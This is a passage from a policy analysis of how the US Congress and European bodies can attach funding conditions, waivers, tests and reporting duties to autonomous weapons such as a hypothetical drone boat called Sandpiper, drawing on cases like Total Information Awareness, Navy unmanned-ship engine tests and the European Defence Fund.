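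For years nobody outside the Pentagon could tell whether the deputy secretary had waived the senior review for any weapon. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the review. Either no weapon had qualified or the deputy secretary had waived the review for those that did. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA now requires notice of each waiver granted under the directive or a successor directive, so if Congress moves the reviews into statute, waivers under that statute may not require notice. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate's NDAA text does not address the directive's waiver process, so it is unclear whether that process would survive.

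Under the Coons-Reed bill, the Pentagon must update its legal review of a weapon already past the development stage before fielding it. The under secretary may "temporarily waive" this requirement "for longer than one year". The drafters probably meant "for no longer than one year". As written, the clause sets no upper limit and, read very literally, could rule out a six-month waiver. The same official both grants the waiver and verifies the weapon. Adding "no" would easily fix the time limit, and a duty to notify the committees would address the second problem.

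Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act has the tightest waiver of the four. The secretary must decide personally and certify the reasons in writing. But the bill does not limit the number of renewals, so a secretary could keep a weapon exempt for its whole service life by signing a new certificate each year. The secretary must give the fuller notice, with test results, only when issuing a waiver for development or fielding, or when the system changes substantially. The bill requires operational test results even with a waiver for development, although there is no finished weapon to test at that stage.

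The wording of Barrett's first version, dated 16 June, sets a higher bar for a waiver, since an imminent threat is rarer than extraordinary circumstances. But it requires no evidence about errors and does not stop the secretary from delegating the decision. The secretary must report how long the waiver will last but can choose any duration. The later text drops the waiver, which makes the ban stricter on paper but also removes the only notice Congress would have received.

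Requiring the secretary's signature suits a decision about a whole weapon system but is impractical for one that a crew makes in seconds. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants a law giving operators at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, because with less time they may only rubber-stamp it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) would let operational commanders waive this minimum and would exempt time-critical defences. Commanders know what is happening in the field, but if dozens of them can grant waivers, someone has to collect the records before Congress can see how common waivers are.

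A waiver for Sandpiper could cover one mission instead of the whole programme:

> **Emergency waiver (illustration)**
>
> The Secretary of Defense may personally waive the ban on operating Sandpiper for one named mission, for up to 90 days, if an attack on United States forces is under way or imminent and no crewed vessel can carry out the mission. Within 48 hours the Secretary shall send the congressional defense committees the reasons and all test results so far. The Secretary may renew the waiver once. No waiver permits a new production contract.

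After 180 days the Navy would have to withdraw the boats, finish the certification or ask Congress for more time, possibly in the middle of a war. Congress might accept that risk because DOT&E would have time to test during a war long enough to outlast the waiver.

### An objection from one committee

The Coons-Reed exemption for weapons without continuous human monitoring depends on the secretary's safety review and applies only if no defence committee objects within 30 days.

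This gives each of four committees a veto over exemptions. In June, 27 members of the Senate Armed Services Committee voted on its NDAA, so 14 senators could block an exemption. The veto may appeal to people who want close oversight, but it is probably unconstitutional.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation, as the law allowed. The same law let either house of Congress cancel a suspension by resolution, and the House cancelled his in 1975. The Court struck down that power by seven votes to two. It reasoned that a decision changing someone's legal rights or duties is legislation, and that the Constitution lets Congress legislate only when both houses pass a bill and present it to the president. The same reasoning surely bars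 a single committee from cancelling an official's decision.

*Chadha* weakens one possible defense of the Coons-Reed clause, which is that the committee cancels nothing because the secretary has no power to exempt a weapon until the 30 days pass without objection. Congress had attached a similar condition to the power to suspend deportations, and that condition did not save the law.

The clause could even leave the secretary with more freedom than its sponsors intended. In *Chadha* the Court struck down the House's veto but kept the official's power to suspend deportations. If a court treated the Coons-Reed clause the same way, the secretary could exempt a weapon by sending a notice and waiting. The bill does not specify what happens to the exemption if the objection clause is struck down. The sponsors could add a sentence ending the exemption in that case, but the Pentagon might then lose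 a useful weapon over a point of constitutional law.

Since 1983, presidents have continued to sign bills in which Congress includes committee vetoes. When Barack Obama signed a spending act in March 2009, he wrote that his administration would notify the committees and consider their views, but would not treat spending decisions as dependent on their approval. Agencies still usually comply, because the same committees write next year's budget.

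Congress could lawfully require notice and a waiting period instead. The secretary would send Congress the evidence and wait 30 or 60 days before using the exemption, and Congress could pass a law to stop him in that time. The Court in *Chadha* distinguished such arrangements from a veto and noted that it had accepted one in 1941. However, the president can veto the new law. If every member votes, overriding him takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, compared with 14 senators under the committee veto. The waiting period should count only days when Congress is in session, or the secretary could send the notice at the start of the August recess. Counting only those days makes the delay longer and harder to predict.

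Congress could instead make the exemption depend on DOT&E finding that the unmonitored weapon is safer. This raises no *Chadha* problem because DOT&E is part of the executive branch. But its director works under the secretary, and its reduced staff might take much longer than 30 days. Gillibrand's joint resolution for each weapon also avoids the problem, because both houses and the president take part.

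### The president's objection as commander in chief

A president might refuse to follow the Sandpiper clause even if it contains no committee veto. The argument would run like this:

1. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief.
2. Command includes choosing weapons and tactics for a fight.
3. Congress cannot take those choices away by statute.
4. Congress cannot do through a funding condition what it cannot do by direct order.
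5. The Sandpiper clause takes such a choice away.

Nobody disputes the first premise, and few dispute the second. A law ordering an admiral to attack from the north would be hard to defend.

The third premise is too broad. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, to "provide and maintain a Navy" and to make rules governing both. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a Navy captain liable for damages for seizing a ship sailing from a French port. His orders from the executive covered such ships, but Congress had authorised seizures only of ships sailing to French ports. In 1952 the Court stopped President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Presidents sometimes win such disputes. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court let the president disregard a law about passports because it found that he alone decides which foreign governments to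 recognise. But that case concerned diplomacy, over which Congress has no express powers equivalent to those it has over the Navy.

Scholars disagree about how much of the president's power of command is protected from Congress. In *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008), David Barron and Martin Lederman found that presidents before 1950 rarely claimed a right to disregard laws about the conduct of war. Barron and Lederman accept, however, that Congress cannot put someone else in charge of the forces. John Yoo, a prominent defender of presidential war powers, argued in 1996 that Congress's proper check on a war is to refuse to pay for it. So even a theory that favours the president leaves Congress in a strong position when it declines to buy a weapon.

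The fourth premise has some support. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946) the Supreme Court struck down a clause that cut off the pay of three named officials, because it punished them without a trial. A rule written as a funding condition can therefore still be unconstitutional. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on certain dealings with China, but the office spent about $3,500 on meetings anyway. The Justice Department concluded that the ban was unconstitutional where it restricted the president's diplomacy, while GAO concluded that the spending had broken the law.

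Zachary Price's *Funding Restrictions and Separation of Powers* (2018) sorts these cases by how much the president's power depends on resources from Congress. A president needs no money from Congress to pardon someone, so Congress should not use money to control pardons. Military command depends on ships, weapons and pay, so Congress has much more room to set conditions. On this view, the fourth premise does little to weaken the case for a clause about buying drone boats.

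Whether the fifth premise holds depends on which part of the clause the president challenges. The ban on production contracts limits what the Navy buys. The ban on operating Sandpiper outside a test range is easier to challenge, since a commander under attack might have working boats and no permission to use them. A law that regulated each shot, like ARI's five-second minimum, would be even easier to challenge. An emergency waiver weakens the objection to the operating ban but lets some untested boats into a fight. Congress should also put the two bans in separate subsections and state that each stands if a court strikes down the other.

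Commanders may want the tests too. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said people must be confident AI will use violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

Courts seldom settle these disputes, so a position the president announces in advance can matter more than who has the better argument. Presidents often announce their positions in a signing statement, a comment issued with a new law. The statement does not change the law, but it can show which clauses the administration may not follow. When Obama signed the fiscal 2014 NDAA in December 2013, he wrote that its rules on Guantánamo transfers would violate the separation of powers in some circumstances. Five months later, the Pentagon sent five detainees to Qatar without the required notice.

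Presidents can also object to reporting requirements. When Joe Biden signed the fiscal 2022 NDAA, he objected that some of the reports it required for committees would contain highly sensitive classified information, and he claimed constitutional authority to prevent its disclosure. The executive branch has also long disputed laws that make officials report to Congress without review by their superiors. A president could use both arguments against the requirement to attach DOT&E's unaltered report. Congress could allow a classified annex and let the secretary add comments, as it already does for major weapons. Readers would then have both accounts and would have to decide which to believe.

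### The $350 billion request

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to provide $350 billion of its defence budget through reconciliation, a fast-track budget process that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, rather than through the annual appropriations acts. The request included $53.6 billion for drones, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

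A reconciliation act appropriates money itself, so a fence on funds "appropriated by this Act" in the annual defence bill would not cover that money. Putting the fence into the reconciliation bill is difficult, because under a Senate rule any senator can challenge a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A party with only 51 senators could therefore pass billions in drone funding without being able to keep a clause that requires proof that operators can stop the drones.

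The request has stalled. In July the House narrowly passed a budget resolution for a much smaller sum, $60 billion for needs arising from the war with Iran, and planned to handle the rest later. By mid-November the Senate had not taken up a budget resolution. Budget director Russell Vought acknowledged in early December that reconciliation was probably no longer an option, though the White House still wanted a $1.5 trillion defence budget through "different vehicles" (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*).

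Senate Republicans have moved nearly $69 billion of the request into their draft of the annual bill. MeriTalk reports that the draft includes an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which supports drone development and buying. That is less than 6% of the $53.6 billion requested for drones, but appropriators could fence it as they do other annual funding. House appropriators had called the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that recurring purchases belong in the annual bills. Their concern was budgeting, but moving those purchases into the annual bills would also help oversight.

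A clause worded as broadly as Sandpiper's can cover the money however the White House finds to provide it. But it may also cover money that members meant to leave alone, such as funds for emergency repairs, so it needs exceptions. A later law can also override it, so somebody has to check each new spending bill for a sentence exempting the programme.

A fence, however worded, cannot recover money that the Pentagon has already committed, so one enacted this winter would come too late for almost all of the 2025 reconciliation money.

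### Moving money between accounts

Congress appropriates money to accounts such as Navy shipbuilding or Army research. The annual defence appropriations act normally lets the secretary transfer several billion dollars between accounts for more urgent, unforeseen needs. The department must notify Congress and may not use a transfer for an item that Congress has denied. The Senate's NDAA for fiscal 2027 also has a section on general transfer authority, according to the contents list published by Bill Sponsor.

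Suppose appropriators fence $40 million "of the funds appropriated under this heading" for Sandpiper. The Navy could transfer $40 million from another account and argue that Congress had appropriated that money under a different heading. It could also argue that Congress had only delayed the purchase, not denied it. Both arguments are open to challenge, but the Navy could sign a contract before anyone resolved them.

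By long custom, the Pentagon asks the defence committees to approve large transfers first, but since *Chadha* that approval has had no clear legal force. In March 2019 the Pentagon transferred $1 billion to help build barriers on the Mexican border, despite a letter from Adam Smith, then chair of the House Armed Services Committee, refusing the request. Opponents sued, but that July the Supreme Court let the spending continue during the case. It found that the government had made a sufficient showing that the challengers had no right to sue over compliance with the transfer law.

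The remedy is to attach the condition to Sandpiper by name, whichever account funds it, and to bar transfers that would bypass it. The Navy would then have less flexibility. If storms damaged the test boats, for example, it could not quickly move money to repair them unless the clause exempted repairs.

Transfers can also take money from an activity that Congress wants to protect. Section 1542 of S. 4784, according to its heading, would limit the "reallocation" of funds for a missile test range in the Pacific. A similar limit could stop the Navy from spending Sandpiper's testing money elsewhere and then saying it could not afford the tests.

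### Stopgap laws

A continuing resolution usually provides money under the terms of the previous year's appropriations acts. If last year's appropriations act required a certificate for an older drone, that requirement normally continues. But a spending restriction in last year's NDAA may lapse if it covered only fiscal 2026 money.

Exemptions create a larger loophole. Defense Daily reports that the White House has asked for them in the next stopgap to increase munitions purchases and support Golden Dome and a new battleship. If Sandpiper were exempted from the ban on new programmes, the Navy could start buying boats before Congress finished the NDAA containing the fence. Legal 500 considers a full-year stopgap a distinct possibility, so that period might not be brief.

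Negotiators can copy the condition into the exemption. They have some leverage because the Pentagon wants the exemption, but they face a shutdown deadline, and a dispute over drone testing could delay pay for people who have nothing to do with drones. A permanent law would avoid the annual gap, although fixing a mistake in it would take another act of Congress.

This year's delays may let negotiators put matching conditions in the NDAA and the final defence spending bill, which would avoid the dispute over whether breaching an NDAA condition violates the Antideficiency Act. Senator Tim Kaine expected the two bills to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

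### Classified accounts

Congress funds secret programmes through accounts detailed only in classified documents. A public clause cannot name a weapon whose existence is secret, and a general clause about "autonomous weapon systems" lets the Pentagon decide in private which secret programmes it covers.

Members with access can write the condition into a classified annex. The public act must then give that annex legal force, because instructions in a committee's report do not bind an agency by themselves. For the most sensitive programmes, the secretary can already leave details out of the normal reports and give them only to the leaders of the defence committees. A clause could require at least that these leaders receive the certificate and test results, with a cleared technical adviser present. Each additional reader raises the risk of a leak, but a few legislators without expert help may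 not notice that a test was too easy.

### AI without a budget line

Money for an aircraft is easier to fence than money for AI, because an aircraft usually has its own line in the budget, while AI is often funded as part of something else. Suppose that in a later year the Navy spends $80 million on Sandpiper: $50 million from procurement for hulls and weapons, $20 million from research for the recognition software, and $10 million from operations for cloud computing. A fence on the procurement money would hold back most of the budget but none of the software funding, so the Navy could still retrain the software and install it on boats it already had.

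Counts of AI projects or uses do not give Congress an amount of money to fence. GAO reported in 2022 that the Pentagon's early inventory listed 685 AI projects, and the department counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Military AI is very unlikely to have shrunk by almost half in those years. The first list counted projects and the second counted uses, and a single project can have several uses or none yet.

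The Pentagon is creating a central office for unmanned systems, but fencing its money would not restrict most spending on the weapons. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the office will recommend investments and develop a faster way of buying, while most of the money for purchases appears to stay with the military services. Section 917 of the Senate's NDAA would create a robotics command with its own budget line. Appropriators could fence that money more easily, but this would affect only what the command itself buys.

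Freezing money for shared infrastructure could disrupt unrelated programs. If Congress froze money for a data centre because one targeting program had not passed its tests, it might also stop other software that runs there, such as a program that schedules aircraft repairs.

Congress could require the Pentagon to label AI spending in its budget documents and give a separate figure for software that selects or recommends targets. Appropriators could then see roughly how much they were funding. But programme offices would have to estimate how to divide shared costs, and a manager who wanted to avoid attention could call the software "automation" or include it in a maintenance contract.

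For a weapon such as Sandpiper, a ban on installing uncertified targeting software on any boat would work better than a fence around one budget line. The ban would apply whether the Navy bought the software, wrote it or copied it from another programme. To enforce it, Congress would need the Navy to keep a current record of which software version each boat carries, even when updates arrive every month, and to let DOT&E inspect that record.

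## Earlier programmes held to tests and reports

Congress has previously tied money to reports and tests for military software and unmanned ships. The Pentagon broke the notice condition in the 2014 Guantánamo exchange, but in other cases it largely did what the law required. Those cases show what Congress can get from a clause like Sandpiper's when officials comply, and how long it can take.

### Total Information Awareness

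In the early 2000s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was developing Total Information Awareness, a system that would search government and commercial records for signs of terrorist plots. Critics feared that it would build files on ordinary Americans, and in February 2003 Congress put a condition on its funding in an appropriations act.

The clause, reproduced in EPIC's *H.J. Res 2 (Public Law 108-7)*, let research continue for 90 days and then cut off all federal money for it unless Congress had received a report. The Senate's original amendment, in EPIC's *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003*, allowed only 60 days. This avoids the main weakness of the percentage fences in S. 4784, because DARPA would have lost access to the money as soon as it missed the deadline. The Congressional Research Service (2003) put funding for the group of programmes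 at $137.5 million in fiscal 2003. If spent evenly, about $50 million of that would have remained at the deadline.

The secretary of defense, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence had to write the report together. They had to explain how each project would spend its money and when it would be ready. They also had to assess the system's likely value against terrorists and its effect on privacy, but they did not have to conclude that the system worked.

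The president could also free the money without a report by certifying that 90 days was too short and that stopping the research would endanger national security. Certification did not set a new deadline, so the clause, read literally, would have let the research continue indefinitely even if Congress never received the report.

The Pentagon delivered its report in May, so the president did not need this option. In the report, DARPA renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness, according to Fox News' *Pentagon Surveillance System to Access Gov't, Commercial Records*. The agency wrote that the old name had led some people to think it meant to compile dossiers on US citizens, and it promised to analyse only legally acquired information. The clause still applied to the renamed project, because it covered "any successor program" and any part that moved to another agency.

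In addition to the report, Congress had to pass a law authorising the system's deployment and appropriate money for that purpose before any agency could use it, except for military operations abroad and some foreign intelligence work. Because this condition required a new statute, it avoided the constitutional problem with committee vetoes.

The report kept the research money available for only about four months. The Pentagon had requested $169.2 million for the programmes for fiscal 2004, but on 25 September 2003 the Senate passed legislation to dismantle the surveillance system, as the ACLU's *Congress Dismantles Total Information Awareness Spy Program* announced.

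Some of the work survived. The conference report on the bill, quoted by beSpacific, funded "tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence" and limited where agencies could deploy them. The February clause had made an exception for foreign intelligence aimed wholly at people who were not "United States persons", a legal term that includes citizens and permanent residents. The new text widened the exception slightly to allow deployment against anyone who was not a citizen, so permanent residents seem to have lost some protection.

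Members of Congress had distrusted the project enough to threaten its funding three months before the report, so the report probably did not turn them against it. But it arrived while they were still working on the next year's spending bill, when they could most easily act on it. Congress should time Sandpiper's reports the same way, and the model clause does this by requiring the secretary to explain any delay by 1 March.

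### A 30-day test for ship engines

Congress set a stricter condition for the Navy's unmanned ships, requiring a test result as well as a document. The Navy wanted large ships to carry missiles and medium ones to carry sensors, with both able to run at sea for at least 30 days without maintenance. In 2020 the Senate Armed Services Committee noted that the prototypes had managed only two to three days, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). The prototypes were also only about a quarter the size of the planned large ship. The Navy still planned to buy seven operational large ships over three years, starting in fiscal 2023.

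Section 122 of the fiscal 2021 NDAA barred the Navy from awarding a construction contract or committing procurement money until each programme had passed Milestone B, the formal approval to begin full development. Before that approval, the Navy had to run at least one propulsion system and one electrical system on land for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance or repair. It also had to demonstrate other critical systems and work out what its operational tests would require. The ships could use only propulsion and electrical systems that had qualified.

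The Senate had wanted 1,080 hours, 50% more than the Navy's own 30-day requirement, with two engines and two generators. Negotiators from the two chambers removed the extra hours and required only one of each system.

Congress also cut the Navy's fiscal 2021 budget for medium and large ships, appropriating about $149 million of the $464 million requested. Russell Vought, the budget director then and now, objected to the cut in prototype funding. He accepted in his letter that the large ship needed "rigorous" testing on land and at sea, so he and the committee disagreed mainly about whether to buy more prototypes before the engines had passed their tests.

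A companion clause dealt with autonomy and weapons. Section 227, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 227* (2021), required the Navy to send Congress an independent assessment of technical risks before using research money to buy one of these vessels. The secretary also had to certify that engineers had demonstrated the critical systems, including autonomous navigation. Those systems had to meet the Pentagon's performance requirements or have a plan for meeting them later, though the Senate's version did not allow a plan as an alternative.

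Section 227 also barred the Navy from fitting offensive weapons until 30 days after the Secretary of Defense certified that the vessel "will comply" with the law of armed conflict and explained how. This restriction is a useful precedent for Sandpiper because it applies to the ship, regardless of which funds pay for the weapons. But the secretary does not have to base the explanation on any particular test.

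### What the engine tests showed

The first engine passed in December 2023, almost three years after the law. The U.S. Navy (2024) announced in March that four systems had passed, and in December that the sixth and last had passed (U.S. Navy, 2024). The law required only one propulsion system to pass, but six industry teams were working on designs, and testing all six kept more engines eligible.

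An engine that breaks down on half its 30-day voyages has an even chance of passing one test. Six successes are better evidence. If all six systems were equally reliable and none had failed an earlier attempt, the results would show with 95% confidence that they could complete at least 61% of such runs, which would still allow breakdowns on nearly four voyages in ten.

The Navy's announcements do not give the number of failed attempts. They place the last test, a 30-day run, within a 78-day period between 19 June and 5 September. The extra time may have gone on preparation, or the engineers may have had to restart the run. A certificate for Sandpiper should list every attempt, so that readers can judge whether the boat passed because it was reliable or by luck.

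### Four years of delay

The Navy moved its first purchase of a large unmanned ship from fiscal 2023 to 2025 and then to 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2025). The Navy said the second delay would reduce the risk of working on requirements, design and machinery tests at the same time. The engine condition therefore partly explains the delay, but it is impossible to tell how much of the four years it caused.

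A 30-day test need not take three years to arrange. In July 2022, 19 months after the law, the Navy extended its study contracts with the six teams, which included the engine work. The extensions cost about $62 million in total. Even if all of that had gone to engines, it would have been about an eighth of the $497.6 million the Navy expected to pay for the first ship.

The Navy then lost interest in the ship. In January 2025 Rear Admiral William Daly, who oversaw requirements for surface ships, said the large vessel had become "exquisite, expensive [and] unpalatable". Later that year the Navy merged its large and medium programmes into one for simpler vessels, the Modular Attack Surface Craft.

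Under the original schedule, the Navy would have bought seven large ships by the end of fiscal 2025. It later estimated the first six would cost $2.1 billion. The engine condition may have saved the Navy from spending that much on a design it no longer wanted, although budget cuts or the Navy's own doubts might have stopped the purchases anyway. A supporter of faster buying could reply that sailors would have learned more from using a few imperfect ships at sea than from testing engines on land.

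### Moving the test from contract to delivery

Congress repealed the engine condition in December 2025 and replaced it with a looser one, section 122 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA.

| | Fiscal 2021 act | Fiscal 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| What has to wait for the test | Construction contracts and procurement spending | Delivery of the finished vessels |
| Systems that must run for 720 hours | Propulsion and electrical | "Any of" the two |
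| Place | On land | On land or at sea |
| Who vouches for the result | The Navy's senior technical authority for that class of ship | The Secretary of the Navy |
| Money held back | All procurement money, except for some equipment the government supplies | Financing payments above 80%, or 90% for small businesses |

The new rule lets construction start sooner and makes the builder carry some of the risk. If a large company builds ten vessels for $400 million, the Navy can pay it up to about $320 million before the test. That leaves the company with about $80 million at stake, but the Navy could have paid most of the price for boats it cannot accept. The words "any of" may also let a builder test the engine and skip the electrical system, even though an electrical failure could leave the vessel just as helpless as an engine failure.

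In September 2026 the Navy ordered 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels, ten from each of three companies, at an average of $40 million each (Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M per vessel* (2026)). The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B* reports that the money came from the 2025 reconciliation law. A fence on annual appropriations would not have covered that money. The new engine condition should still apply, because it restricts what the Navy may sign and accept for any programme of this kind, whichever law funds it.

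Before the awards, each boat had to travel more than 360 nautical miles in about 26 hours with only one command from its control station. The Navy had asked for vessels that could travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which would take 100 hours. The trial covered about a seventh of that distance at little more than half the speed. It also measured how well a boat operates without people, whereas Sandpiper would need a test in which operators interrupt the boat repeatedly and without warning.

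Another condition in the fiscal 2026 act shows the risk of naming a programme too narrowly. Section 130 barred contracts to build the first version of the Modular Attack Surface Craft until the secretary certified that it would have no systems for supporting a crew. Three months later the Navy replaced the programme with a "marketplace", in which companies compete with boats they have already developed. There is no sign that it did so to escape the condition, but its lawyers could now argue that section 130 does not apply to the boats it buys. The 2003 clause on Total Information Awareness was harder to avoid this way because it also covered successor programmes.

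The Navy left Blue Water Autonomy and Saildrone out of the competition, and both companies have sued, claiming that it did not follow its own selection criteria. Like the rival boatbuilder imagined for Sandpiper, they are suing over who gets the work.

### Orca, ordered before the tests

The Senate's 2020 bill would have required a similar certification for large underwater drones, but negotiators removed them from section 227. The Navy had already ordered five Orcas, unmanned submarines about the size of a subway car that would lay mines, in fiscal 2019 to meet what it classed as an emerging operational need.

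In a June 2024 assessment quoted by the Congressional Research Service, GAO found that the Navy expected to receive the five vehicles three years late because of manufacturing delays and battery problems. The cost was at least $242 million above the 2016 estimate, an increase of 64%. The Navy had also bought another vehicle to improve the batteries and software while it waited.

Ordering early also caused a software problem. The Navy signed the contract before it had put its current standards for autonomy software in place, so the Orcas would arrive with proprietary software. The Navy expected to pay the contractor for later changes. For a weapon that needs frequent updates, those payments could add up to more over its lifetime than the cost of a short delay at the start.

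Congress made engine tests a condition of buying the large surface ship but not Orca, and both fell years behind. The comparison is weak because a submarine with new batteries is harder to build than a ship with diesel engines, and Congress also cut Orca's budget. Still, Orca's delay is some evidence against the assumption that the Navy would get weapons on time if Congress stopped requiring tests first.

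### The argument for moving faster

In his January memo, Hegseth treats slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Officials and senators made a similar argument about unmanned ships in April, at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026). Senator Rick Scott, the Florida Republican who chaired it, listed China among the country's enemies and warned that they were "moving fast". He complained that the Navy had wanted to keep studying medium vessels until 2029. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque said the fleet needed a faster cycle "than traditional prototyping and testing can provide".

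They argue that a rival gains an advantage every month that American forces wait for a useful weapon. A funding condition delays good weapons along with bad ones, and crews may find faults in real use that testers would miss. The argument is strongest for a cheap boat with nobody aboard, because the Navy may lose $40 million if the engine fails far from land, but no sailors would die.

However, waiting weakens the military only if the weapon would have worked. In 2020, buying more ships would not have given the Navy vessels that could run for 30 days, since its prototypes stopped after three days. A delay would have given China little advantage, because the ships would have broken down on the way to the Pacific.

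The 720-hour rule could still have excluded a useful boat. The Navy had chosen 30 days for long ocean voyages, but Congress made that the minimum for every medium and large unmanned vessel, including one that might patrol near a port for three days and return for maintenance. A numerical threshold is easy to check, but it should match the weapon's mission. For Sandpiper, how quickly an operator can stop an attack near a ferry matters more than whether the engine can run for a month.

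Tests were only one reason for the slow progress. Scott said companies had told him they did not know what the Navy wanted them to build. Rebecca Gassler, then in charge of the Navy's robotic programmes, testified that the constraint was "no longer engineering" but the ability to adopt new technology quickly. The Navy removed her in August, after eight months in the job. Her acting successor has dropped the requirements for high speed and refuelling at sea from the next round of the competition, and redesigning a boat for new requirements can take a builder as long as a test would.

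The medium-vessel competition also shows that testing can be quick. The Navy opened it in March and placed orders in September, after sea trials. Three companies that completed the trials but won no order received $15 million each. Such payments give builders a reason to finish tests quickly, and a fence puts pressure on the department. Congress could use both for Sandpiper by paying the builder to finish the stop tests and barring a production contract until the boat passes them. The payment should not depend on a favourable result, or the builder would have a reason to hide failures.

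### What a late failure costs

The Senate committee argued in 2020 that testing engines first would deliver reliable ships sooner than the Navy's plan. House members similarly argued that going straight from development into mass production would repeat the Navy's earlier shipbuilding failures. Orca is the best evidence for their side. The evidence from the large ship is inconclusive because the Navy dropped it before anyone could see whether the early tests had saved time.

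The disagreement depends on how the expected cost of a hidden fault compares with the value of having the boats sooner. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that Sandpiper has a hidden hardware fault, and that repairs cost $2 million per boat. If the Navy finds the fault after building 40 boats, it pays $80 million, so the expected cost of skipping the test is $20 million. If the test would delay the boats by five months, it is worth doing on these figures as long as having the boats sooner is worth less than $4 million a month. That may well be true in peacetime, but a month of protection could be worth far more during an attack on the harbour.

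The sum leaves out the people a faulty boat might kill, for example by attacking a ferry. Those deaths are a much stronger reason to test a weapon than the repair bill, and a later software update cannot undo them. The argument about repair costs is also weaker for AI than for engines, because corrected software is cheap to copy to all 40 boats unless a contract like Orca's makes each change expensive.

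People who favour early tests also argue that a failure in service destroys users' trust. None of these cases is a good test of that claim. Total Information Awareness lost the confidence of legislators and the public over privacy, before any failure in use, and its report did not win that confidence back. The case also offers little support to either side of the argument about speed, because research continued while officials wrote the report.

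Basumallik and colleagues contrast Hegseth's memo with the fiscal 2026 NDAA's rule on weighing delay against security, which applies to security requirements for AI contractors. A report on Sandpiper could similarly compare the delay from testing with its benefit by stating how many months each test adds and what fault it is meant to find.

Some tests would add very little time. Sandpiper's 299 trials would take 30 days, the same length as the engine run. If the Navy ran the trials on its first few boats while the builder prepared the yard and ordered parts at its own expense, the condition might not delay the start of production.

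## Funding conditions in Europe

European legislatures have different powers over defence funding from the US Congress, which usually provides money and then withholds it until the Pentagon delivers a report. The European Parliament helps write the rules for EU defence grants but does not choose the projects. A committee of the German parliament votes on individual contracts, while British members of Parliament approve totals for the whole defence ministry.

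### The EU's ban on funding some autonomous weapons

The European Defence Fund pays companies and research institutes in different countries to develop military technology together. By March 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had committed €5.4 billion and had 162 projects under way, none of them finished, according to *The European Defence Fund* (European Commission, 2025).

*Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which set up the European Defence Fund, bars it from supporting lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against people. The Fund can still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

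Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for the campaign group Article 36, found that the Commission's draft mentioned the banned weapons only in its preamble. The Parliament moved the issue into the binding text, and its first version did not limit the ban to strikes on people. The final version narrowed the ban by adding that limit and the exceptions. It requires only that human control be possible. All 27 governments voted for the final version, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks.

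The regulation does not define the phrase. Suppose three European companies want a grant to develop a boat like Sandpiper. The ban might seem to apply because the boat would attack small craft that may have crews, but the companies could argue that the stop command makes human control possible, or that a boat guarding a harbour is a defensive countermeasure. Even if the boat also had an unsupervised mode, they could argue that control was still possible in the supervised one.

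The loitering munition is a harder case because its operator can call off an attack only until jamming cuts the radio link, and its target is a radar vehicle with soldiers inside. The Commission would have to decide whether attacking the vehicle is a strike against people or against equipment.

### From self-assessment to grant

The Commission checks a project before it signs the grant agreement:

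1. The companies assess the ethics of their own proposal by filling in a questionnaire.
2. The Commission screens the proposal with help from outside experts.
3. If the proposal raises serious ethical issues, the Commission may carry out a fuller assessment.
4. The Commission must reject an unacceptable proposal. If it funds sensitive work, it writes the conditions into the grant agreement.

The questionnaire in the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) covers several of the problems that would arise with Sandpiper. Applicants must identify the weapon's automated functions and consider whether AI could make it indiscriminate. If the weapon can defend itself autonomously, they must also consider whether it can reliably distinguish threats from everything else. They must then explain how people will keep meaningful control. At this stage the weapon usually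 hasn't been built, so applicants can offer plans but no test results.

The European Commission screened 142 proposals from the 2021 to 2023 calls and carried out six full assessments (about 4%), according to its *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025). The evaluation's summary of the screening does not give the results of those assessments.

No refusal under the autonomous weapons rule seems to have become public. According to *The European Defence Fund* (Brunet, 2024), a critical report for a Barcelona peace research centre, the Commission told a member of the European Parliament in April 2024 that it had not rejected any proposal that had received conditional clearance. The rule may still have deterred companies from submitting projects that would break it, because the guidance for applicants repeats the ban, but lenient screening would also explain the lack of rejections.

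At least one grant came with conditions. The Fund gave €75 million to EPIIC, which is developing fighter cockpits from which pilots would also supervise drones. The Commission told the Parliament that the grant agreement contains ethical conditions and that it monitors whether the companies follow them. It did not describe the conditions, so outsiders cannot tell whether they require anything the companies were not already planning.

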